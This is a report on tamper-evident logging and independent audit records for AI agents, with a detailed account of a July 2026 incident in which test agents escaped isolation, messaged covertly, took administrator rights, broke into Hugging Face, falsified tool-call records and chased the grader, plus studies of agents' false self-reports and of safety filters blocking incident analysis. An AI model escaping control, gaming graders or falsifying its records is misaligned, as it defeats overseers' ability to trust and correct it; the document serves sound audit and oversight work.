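# Independent record-keeping and observability for governing AI agents

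## What is recorded about an AI agent, and how the record can fail

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, sending email, changing database records or moving money. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It carries out the model's requests and normally also writes the log of the run. The platform consists of the harness, the machines it runs on (the hosts) and the services around it.

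When a customer, court or regulator asks what an agent did, the answer usually comes from a log that the agent's own harness wrote on machines the operator administers. That log may be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell from the log alone. An independent record gives the outsider something to compare it with, because a party or component that the audited party does not control records the same events.

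### One refund, from instruction to effect

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, describes in general terms the loop an AI agent runs. For example, a customer might tell a retailer's support agent, which can issue refunds, that a $900 espresso machine arrived broken. The harness sends the message to the model with the retailer's instructions and a list of tools. The model returns output that selects the "issue refund" tool and gives an order number and an amount. The harness calls the payment provider and passes the result back to the model, which either requests another call or finishes with a reply to the customer.

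The model produces text, and the harness turns that text into a tool call, such as a request to a payment provider. Every ordinary tool call therefore passes through the harness, which makes it a convenient place for logging but also a single point of failure for the log.

Three kinds of record matter for this refund. The audit trail is a time-ordered record of the agent's actions that someone else can later check. The policy record covers which rules were in force, in which version, and who changed them. Control evidence is the record that a safeguard, such as an approval or a block, operated on a given action. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $500.

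| When | Entry | Writer | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Version 3 of the refund rule takes effect; finance manager lowers the limit from $750 to $500 | Policy system | Policy record |
| 4 March, 10:02:05 | Customer message arrives, order 2217 | Harness | Audit trail |
| 10:02:09 | Model requests a refund of $900 on order 2217 | Harness | Audit trail |
| 10:02:10 | Check against version 3: above the limit, hold | Approval service | Control evidence |
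| 10:14:30 | Supervisor approves $900 on order 2217 | Approval service | Control evidence |
| 10:14:31 | Harness sends the refund call | Harness | Audit trail |
| 10:14:33 | Provider replies "refunded", with a reference number | Harness | Audit trail |

The payment provider also has its own ledger entry for the $900, which the retailer's harness did not write and cannot change.

An auditor cannot judge this refund from the audit trail alone. They also need the version of the approval rule in force on 4 March and the approval service's record of whether anyone approved the refund. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting human decisions in the same trail as the technical events. The design has entries for approvals, attestations (signed-off statements about, say, data licences) and waivers, each with an owner,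 a reason and a scope. If a waiver raised the limit to $1,000 for a holiday week, an unapproved $900 refund that week would be legitimate, but an auditor who never saw the waiver would call it a violation.

Failed attempts belong in the record too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, and retries with altered content. Similarly, the retailer's agent might request a $900 refund and, when the check blocks it, issue two refunds of $450. A record of only completed actions would show two ordinary refunds below the limit, without the blocked request that reveals the agent split the sum.

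### Why debugging logs are a poor substitute

Most operators already collect a great deal of observability data about their agents, which engineers use to see why a system is slow, expensive or failing. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a paper from a vendor of governance software, distinguishes data on how long an agent took, what resources it used and what path it followed from the evidence governance requires, which must show whether an action was authorised, whether it conformed to policy and whether anyone can verify it.

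The difference extends to individual fields. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for this kind of data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the model, the number of tokens (the units of text for which model providers usually charge) and the type of any error. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name for each tool call, but makes the call's arguments and result opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. This default is sensible for debugging, but it could leave the retailer with an entry that shows the refund tool ran without an error and omits the amount and the payee.

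Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance with the rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events the log holds. For example, a log without refund amounts is not enough to determine whether an agent followed the rule "Refunds above $500 need approval."

Debugging data is also incomplete by design, because systems often keep only a sample of it. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that in a busy system, 1% of traces or fewer (a trace is the linked data of one request) often represents the rest very accurately. One common method selects traces by their identifiers, while another waits until a trace is complete and favours errors or slow requests. Neither method distinguishes a fraudulent refund that goes through quickly and without an error from healthy traffic, so its trace can be dropped. This becomes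 a problem when an operator offers debugging logs as an audit trail. The same guidance advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data.

Guidance written for accountability recommends fuller records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that include rejected plans. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar list from the compliance literature, which adds the human who authorised the action and the outcome of the policy check. That literature also stresses that the system should create the record at the time of the event, not reconstruct it after the workflow ends. Recording this much detail puts privacy at risk, since a full refund record holds a customer's complaint and payment details.

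### Four properties of a record

A record with all the right fields can still be unreliable. Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since it was written. A refund log loses integrity, for example, if an administrator later changes a $900 refund to $90.

Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. Suppose the connection drops just after the harness sends the refund, and the harness tries again. The customer receives both refunds, $1,800 in total, but the log holds only one. The log is incomplete, although its integrity is intact because nobody has altered it.

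Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness. Occurrence also differs from integrity. If the harness records a refund that never took place and nobody alters the entry afterwards, the entry has integrity but is false.

How far an entry can be trusted therefore depends largely on authorship, meaning whether a reader can establish who or what wrote it. In the table above, the line "Supervisor approves $900" comes from the approval service, where the supervisor signed in. If the harness had written the same line, the software under examination would be reporting that someone approved its own action. An auditor who cannot tell which of the two wrote the line cannot judge how far to trust it.

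Availability means that the people entitled to check a record can get it when they need it. If a retailer deletes refund logs after 30 days, the logs are gone when a customer disputes a charge on day 60. An intruder can also deliberately make records unavailable by wiping the disk.

### Four situations

Which of these properties survive depends on what has gone wrong and how far the damage reaches. A trust domain is the set of systems and people that one compromise or one administrator can control. Two logs in the same trust domain are little better than one, because whoever can falsify the first can falsify the second. Most cases fall into four situations.

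1. The agent misbehaves but the harness is sound. A customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the model requests a refund to a stranger's account. The harness logs the request exactly as the model made it.
2. The harness writes falsely or leaves things out. A faulty update makes it log $90 for a $900 refund, or skip retries. The model may have behaved impeccably.
3. An intruder or an agent controls the host or the platform. Whoever holds administrator rights on the machine can edit files, stop the logging and copy any secret key stored there.
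4. The operator itself edits the record. The retailer learns that its agent has overpaid hundreds of customers and cleans up the log before the auditors arrive.

An auditor can trust less of the system as the problem moves from the agent to the harness to the host. If only the agent misbehaves, the harness log is still good evidence of every call that went through the harness, though the model's account of its reasons is unreliable. If the harness is faulty, its log is also in doubt, and the auditor has to turn to records from the approval service or the payment provider. If someone controls the host, nothing stored on it can be trusted, though copies sent elsewhere beforehand may still be reliable. A small mistake can turn the first case into the third if it lets an agent that can run commands gain administrator rights.

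An operator can edit its own record without breaking into any system. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes a control for protecting audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion. But the retailer's own administrators are authorised, so only records outside the retailer's trust domain, such as the provider's ledger or the customer's bank statement, help against changes they make.

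Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) base their design on this reasoning in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft also addressed to the IETF. The user, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour, and a shared identifier links the three records. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot on its own give a third party a record that nobody can later deny. They acknowledge that the design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of an operator who colludes with everyone else in the chain.

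### Hashes, signatures and a three-entry chain

Nearly every proposal for protecting such records uses two tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint.

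A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but the text may still be false, and someone other than the owner may have signed it.

A hash chain applies the first tool to a whole log. In the version that Ojewale and colleagues built, each entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint and its own, which the software computes from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint together:

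fingerprint(n) = SHA-256( entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1) )

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". To verify the log, an auditor starts at the first entry, recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. In place of SHA-256, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the refund in dollars, and keep the remainder after division by 997. Start from 7. With refunds of $40, $900 and $25, the first fingerprint is 31 × 7 + 40 = 257. The second is the remainder of 31 × 257 + 900 = 8,867, which is 891. The third is the remainder of 31 × 891 + 25 = 27,646, which is 727. (As a real hash the formula would be hopeless: a refund of $1,897 gives the same second fingerprint as one of $900. SHA-256 exists to make such coincidences practically impossible to find.)

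| Entry | Original log | Amount edited, fingerprints left alone | Amount edited, chain recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40, 257 | $40, 257 | $40, 257 |
| 2 | $900, 891 | $90, 891 | $90, 81 |
| 3 | $25, 727 | $25, 727 | $25, 542 |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails at entry 2 | Passes |

If someone changes $900 to $90 and nothing else, the auditor catches it by computing 81 for the second entry and finding 891 recorded. Correcting that one fingerprint only moves the mismatch to the third entry, where the auditor now computes 542 and finds 727. But an editor who can write to the whole file can correct every later fingerprint too. The resulting chain, 257, 81, 542, is fully consistent, and nothing in it shows that it replaced another.

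The remedy is a checkpoint, a short summary of the log at one moment, usually its length and latest fingerprint. Suppose that on the evening of 4 March the retailer sends "3 entries, 727" to an outside accountant. The rewritten log ends in 542, which doesn't match the accountant's copy. The checkpoint does not show which entry changed or what it used to contain. It covers only what the log held when the checkpoint was sent, and it cannot reveal edits made before then.

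The chain's length matters as well, because if someone deletes the entry for the third refund, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for a chain without a checkpoint, though they do list outside timestamping and transparency services among the stronger options. Larger systems often arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree so that proving an entry is present still takes little computation. Placing checkpoints where the log keeper cannot change them is called anchoring.

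Signing a log protects it only against people who don't have the signing key. Nian and colleagues rank integrity protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking is fair against an outsider, but an editor who has the signing key can recompute the fingerprints and sign them again, so against that editor a signed log is no stronger than a plain chain. This is easy to overlook, as in Quadri's KYA, which lists a compromised operator who modifies historical records among its threats. KYA counters these threats with a chain of keyed hashes, in which one secret key both creates and checks each fingerprint, but it also assumes that the operator who holds the key is trusted. The chain would expose edits by an intruder without the key, but not edits by the retailer to its own log.

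Chains and checkpoints also protect only what the harness wrote. If a faulty update logged $90 when $900 left the account, every fingerprint, signature and checkpoint will still verify. They will verify even if a refund never reached the log, although the payment is in the provider's ledger. Zhao proves that a log's integrity cannot establish its completeness.

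## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: investigating with records the agents could reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but from 8 July they left each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and reached the internet through it. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They took over a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up, and from there entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed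 the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own.

The AI evaluation organisation METR, working with the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Investigators had to piece together what the agents did from records in at least five places, and the agents had some access to all of them.

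| Record | Where it was | What it covers | What the agents could do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of agent runs | OpenAI | Each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results | Some falsified individual tool-call entries |
| Message store in Artifactory | OpenAI | Messages and files the agents exchanged | Write freely; later, act as administrator |
| Sandbox logs | A Modal customer's sandbox | Commands the agents ran from there | Run commands as administrator |
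| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on the attacked machines and interfaces | Fully control at least one machine |
| Stored files | A user's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Credentials and data the agents had parked there | Write with the user's leaked credentials |

Once the agents gained administrator rights, they controlled part of OpenAI's platform, so investigators could no longer trust the data stored there without checking it. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs or the customer's sandbox, so investigators could have used records from them to detect whether OpenAI had edited its own.

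### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity twice before the attack. According to OpenAI, a security tool flagged unusual network scanning on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

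The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had taken Artifactory down late the previous evening. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the installation offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt installation came online on 6 July, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or its significance. Agents started a new board on 8 July.

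On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to identity systems, which responders linked to another ExploitGym run. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

The records behind the first two alerts were accurate, and the responders drew largely correct conclusions from them. But the on-call staff let the run continue in June, and what the responders had learned about the board did not reach the leaders in July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

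The transcripts contained clearer evidence than the network alerts. METR quotes one agent's reasoning on finding the board, which begins "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. In August, it said it aimed to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. In October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reported that OpenAI now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says the monitors it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement after studying the incident.

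### Rebuilding 17,600 actions from a third party's sandbox

Hugging Face's platform logs covered what happened on its own systems, but not what the agents had done elsewhere to prepare. While fighting off the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its analysts used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They then grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and matched them to records from Hugging Face's data-processing machines and interfaces.

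The sandbox log shows what an agent sent, and the platform log shows what arrived. The evidence for an action is much stronger when it appears in both logs than when it appears only in the sandbox log, which agents with administrator rights could have altered. Hugging Face's summary does not give the number of actions that appear in both.

A day-by-day count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows how much the sandbox logs added. It lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials only on 10 July, so Hugging Face's own systems would have recorded little of what they did on 9 July, when about a fifth of the actions took place.

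The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. It deciphered most, but not all, of the material the agents had encrypted. Its reassuring findings rest on the same incomplete records. The blogger Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing left the environment.

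It is also hard to infer motive from logs of commands. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which had the agents' recorded reasoning, reached a somewhat different conclusion. An AI model labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its labels, 97 were interested in the automated scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 in solutions or the records of earlier attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives often overlap, so Hugging Face's inference was incomplete but not unreasonable.

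### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with finding the intrusion and analyzing it. A language model was already separating real signals from noise in the company's security data, and the pattern it picked out exposed the attack. Hugging Face then ran AI analysis agents over the full log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

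Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models for analysis through their providers' interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The technology site Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company.

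Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before they need one. Alternatively, the provider can exempt investigators from its filters. According to the news site The Record, OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users access to its models without the restrictive filters. The filters also blocked METR's analysis inside OpenAI until the company switched them off for METR. An investigator who relies on a hosted model therefore needs the provider's cooperation, which is awkward if the provider is also the company under investigation.

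### An account and a hostname in both sets of evidence

On 16 July Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know which model had driven it, or even whether the model was hosted or had downloadable weights. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they had anything to do with Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

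While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI traced files from an ExploitGym run to a single storage account at Organization 1, which the agents had been using as a staging area. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory installation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

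The matching credentials suggested a connection. Coincidence became much less likely because the account was the agents' own staging area and the hostname belonged to OpenAI. Neither company could have made the match using only its own evidence.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design relies on a shared identifier to link separate records. Nobody had planned one in this case, but the agents accidentally supplied it by reusing the same account. If they had used a new account for each task, the match would have been harder to find.

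### Testing one record against another

METR and Redwood worked mainly with two datasets from OpenAI. One was a copy of the agents' message store, which had about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

METR used the messages to test whether the transcripts were complete, since each message on the board should have a matching post action in its author's transcript. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR sampled 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could find the matching action for only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, and the company estimated from a larger sample that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

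OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. METR already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, but no author for the last one. METR concluded that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because some transcripts stopped early and the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 93% runs from about 86% to 97%. METR's separate estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the activity is consistent with that range.

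This test finds a missing transcript only if the agent left a message on the board. Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied section held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR thought this plausible but did not examine it carefully.

Complete transcripts can also be wrong. At least 96 contain falsified tool-call entries, which misstate what an agent ran or what came back. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified entries, because they were false when first written. A recorder at the operating-system boundary might have contradicted them, if the agents could not reach it.

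The figure of 96 is also a minimum. METR's first search for deceptive behaviour missed all the falsified entries, and the later search that found them missed at least one known case. METR cannot rule out subtler falsification that its searches would not detect, but it considers this unlikely because agents that had learned to hide falsification completely would probably have left some partly successful attempts behind, and it found none.

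OpenAI says that none of the attempts to manipulate tool records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used similar transcripts. These statements could both be true if graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts during training, which that part of its report is about. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

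### Times and deletions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. METR estimated the missing times from points where a transcript happened to show the time, such as when an agent ran a command that returns the date, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To test the method, METR hid known times and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 hidden times, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

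That test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has others close to it. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which were estimates. This is accurate enough to show how the attack developed over five days, but not always to show which of two agents acted first. For example, three agents seemed to have falsified a tool-call entry before the agent whose version spread across the board, but METR could not rule out a timing error.

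A more serious weakness of the message store is that agents could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded, and it saw little reason for agents to tamper with the messages. Its caveat concerns 19 July, a day for which it had no transcripts. But the messages may have been at risk for longer, since both METR and OpenAI report that agents had already obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July. A daily checkpoint stored outside OpenAI's systems would have shown whether messages had changed after it was taken.

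It was also hard to tell who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent posted by mistake under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, METR counted 19 agents that had published keys and 429 signed messages. But nothing tied a key to a particular agent beyond that agent's own first claim. METR established who wrote most of the board's messages by tracing them back to the transcripts.

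### Errors in the AI analysis

Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all. METR gave most of the work to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used roughly $400,000 in API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's staff read many messages and some transcript excerpts themselves, but they often had to accept conclusions they could not check.

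They did catch some errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes it found, but also says nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

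The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Such errors are harder to catch than wrong numbers because a summary can mislead even when every detail is accurate.

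GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. Hugging Face had used a model from an unrelated company on its own machines, so its analysis did not depend on OpenAI in this way. However, Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for that model, while METR describes its own failures at length.

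### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. They spent six days on site over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free API credits.

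Some readers of the report objected that these terms left out the most important evidence. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and critics argued that nobody could explain the incident without the transcripts in which that behaviour began. They thought METR should have insisted on getting the transcripts or withdrawn. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had itself said that a full investigation would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, and it expected this to take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither task.

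METR stated these limits openly and agreed the main terms with OpenAI at the outset. It was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, whatever else OpenAI removed. According to a notice at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The restrictions METR mentions include the removal of details about how often containers reset and a limit of thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Its private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100.

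The extra data OpenAI provided is the best evidence that the investigation had some independence in practice. The original plan was two days on site. METR found that its first transcripts were incomplete and said so in its drafts. On 3 August it asked for a broader set, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because the full set would take too long to assemble. OpenAI then confirmed the gap through its own check, invited the investigators back and gave them the larger set. They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool-call entries. A report based on the first two visits would have missed one of its main findings, and OpenAI decided whether a third visit took place.

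METR also says that it did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. This pressure would not appear in any contract terms.

The critics are right that the investigation could not explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR had one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and for the ten days before the rebuild it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Its account of 7 to 13 July is stronger because it could check one record against another, though both came from OpenAI. That check would reveal a careless omission, as it did with the first set of transcripts, but not a deliberate one in which OpenAI removed an agent's transcript and its messages together. To rule that out, METR would need to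 compare OpenAI's records with outside ones, such as Hugging Face's.

METR made such a comparison on at least one point. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access at that time. Other details remain unsettled. The METR and OpenAI reports, published on the same day, both describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. METR says the agent found two that worked, while OpenAI says 14. Hugging Face issued the credentials, so it is best placed to say which number is right.

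## The Hearsay experiment: checking an agent's record against a second one

METR could test OpenAI's transcripts because the agents had also left messages on a board. An auditor usually has only the log that the harness wrote. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can establish from such a log, and how much more the reader can establish with a second record that the harness did not write. They published the study in September and extended it in November.

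### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

The study begins with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The researchers found that none keeps a tamper-evident record that an outsider can check against something the framework itself did not write. Three partly meet this standard because they keep an append-only audit log, but a reader still has to trust the software that wrote it. The other thirteen keep no such record, save the session only to resume it later, or rewrite and delete earlier entries in normal use. The researchers did not count a hash chain that a framework computes over its own log, since the framework could recompute it after an edit.

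Two AI models scored the frameworks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each one three times and had to quote the lines of code behind its verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the work. Neither found a framework that qualified. People re-judged only one of the sixteen verdicts, for a framework called aider, because the two models disagreed about it. The finding that no framework qualified is therefore better supported than the split between three and thirteen. The audit leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. An operator can also add outside logging to any of these frameworks.

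### Runs, readers and altered copies

Dai and colleagues then ran five of the frameworks (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Every task is a codebase with a fault that makes a test fail. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in these main runs. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 used GPT-5.5 on three of the frameworks.

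Three models read the records: Claude Sonnet 5 again, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received the harness's record of a run and two documents from the benchmark: the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes. Each model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and quote supporting passages. Five people answered the question about the fault for one run of each task.

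A script labelled every quotation by who wrote the passage. In one record, a tool's output shows that a test file was unchanged, and in the next message the agent writes that all checks pass. The script counts the output as corroborated and the agent's sentence as narration. This standard is lenient, because the harness recorded the tool's output too. A stricter label, independent evidence, covers only passages that the harness did not write.

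To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made an altered copy of each of 115 records. They deleted an entry in 46 copies, reworded one in 28 and invented one in 41. They showed Claude Sonnet 5 both versions side by side and repaired the editing script until the model could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. After five rounds, it identified the altered copy in 57.5% of the pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 60.9%, which is above chance, so some edits still left traces. The three models and a panel of 20 people then judged single copies without seeing the other version.

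### What readers could establish from the record

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations the reader called corroborated | Quotations the script found corroborated | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

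The record does help. The three models named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs when they had only the final code. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 64% with the two benchmark documents and 91% once it also had the record. These figures may be somewhat high, because models graded the answers. Three people graded 25 of the answers that were based on the record and accepted 12, while the model graders had accepted 18.

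All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would do so again on the runs that GPT-5.5 drove, and it did, by 30 points. By the stricter label, only 16% to 22% of the quotations were independent evidence, and all of those came from the two benchmark documents. The share was 49% to 70% for quotations about the fault and 2% to 9% for quotations about the agent's steps. A reader could therefore prove what had been wrong with the code, but had little beyond the harness's own record to show what the agent had done, which incident investigations usually depend on.

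The detection rates are hard to interpret without the false alarm rates. Suppose an auditor gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,000 records, of which 100 are altered. At the measured rates, it would flag about 85 of the altered records and 375 of the sound ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 of the altered records and 47 of the sound ones. Deletions are especially hard to detect. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 22% of the copies with a deleted entry and 20% of the unaltered copies.

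### How much agents leave out of their own reports

When Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed a run, it tended to quote the agent. Developers also rely on the agent's own account, because a coding agent normally ends its work with a short report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logged tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, the reports left out about 91% of the agent's actions.

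Much of that gap arises because reports make far fewer claims than sessions have actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The study matches each claim to at most one action, so a report of that length can cover at most 7% of the actions in such a session. A report that mentioned every file the agent opened would be as long as the log and useless as a summary. Omission was only about 1.6 points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is a weak warning sign. A report that omits most actions is still poor evidence of what happened. A model that saw only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

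False claims are a more serious problem than missing ones. One agent reported that all tests passed, although the log shows no test run. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), although the log shows only commands that inspect existing work. The study cannot establish how common false claims are. A model judged 35% of all claims unsupported, but it was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, the model accepted 67%, while a person accepted 36% of the same claims. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it.

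Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich check the report against the log of tool calls, which they treat as the truth. But the harness writes that log, and the log can also be wrong.

### A false record with a valid hash chain

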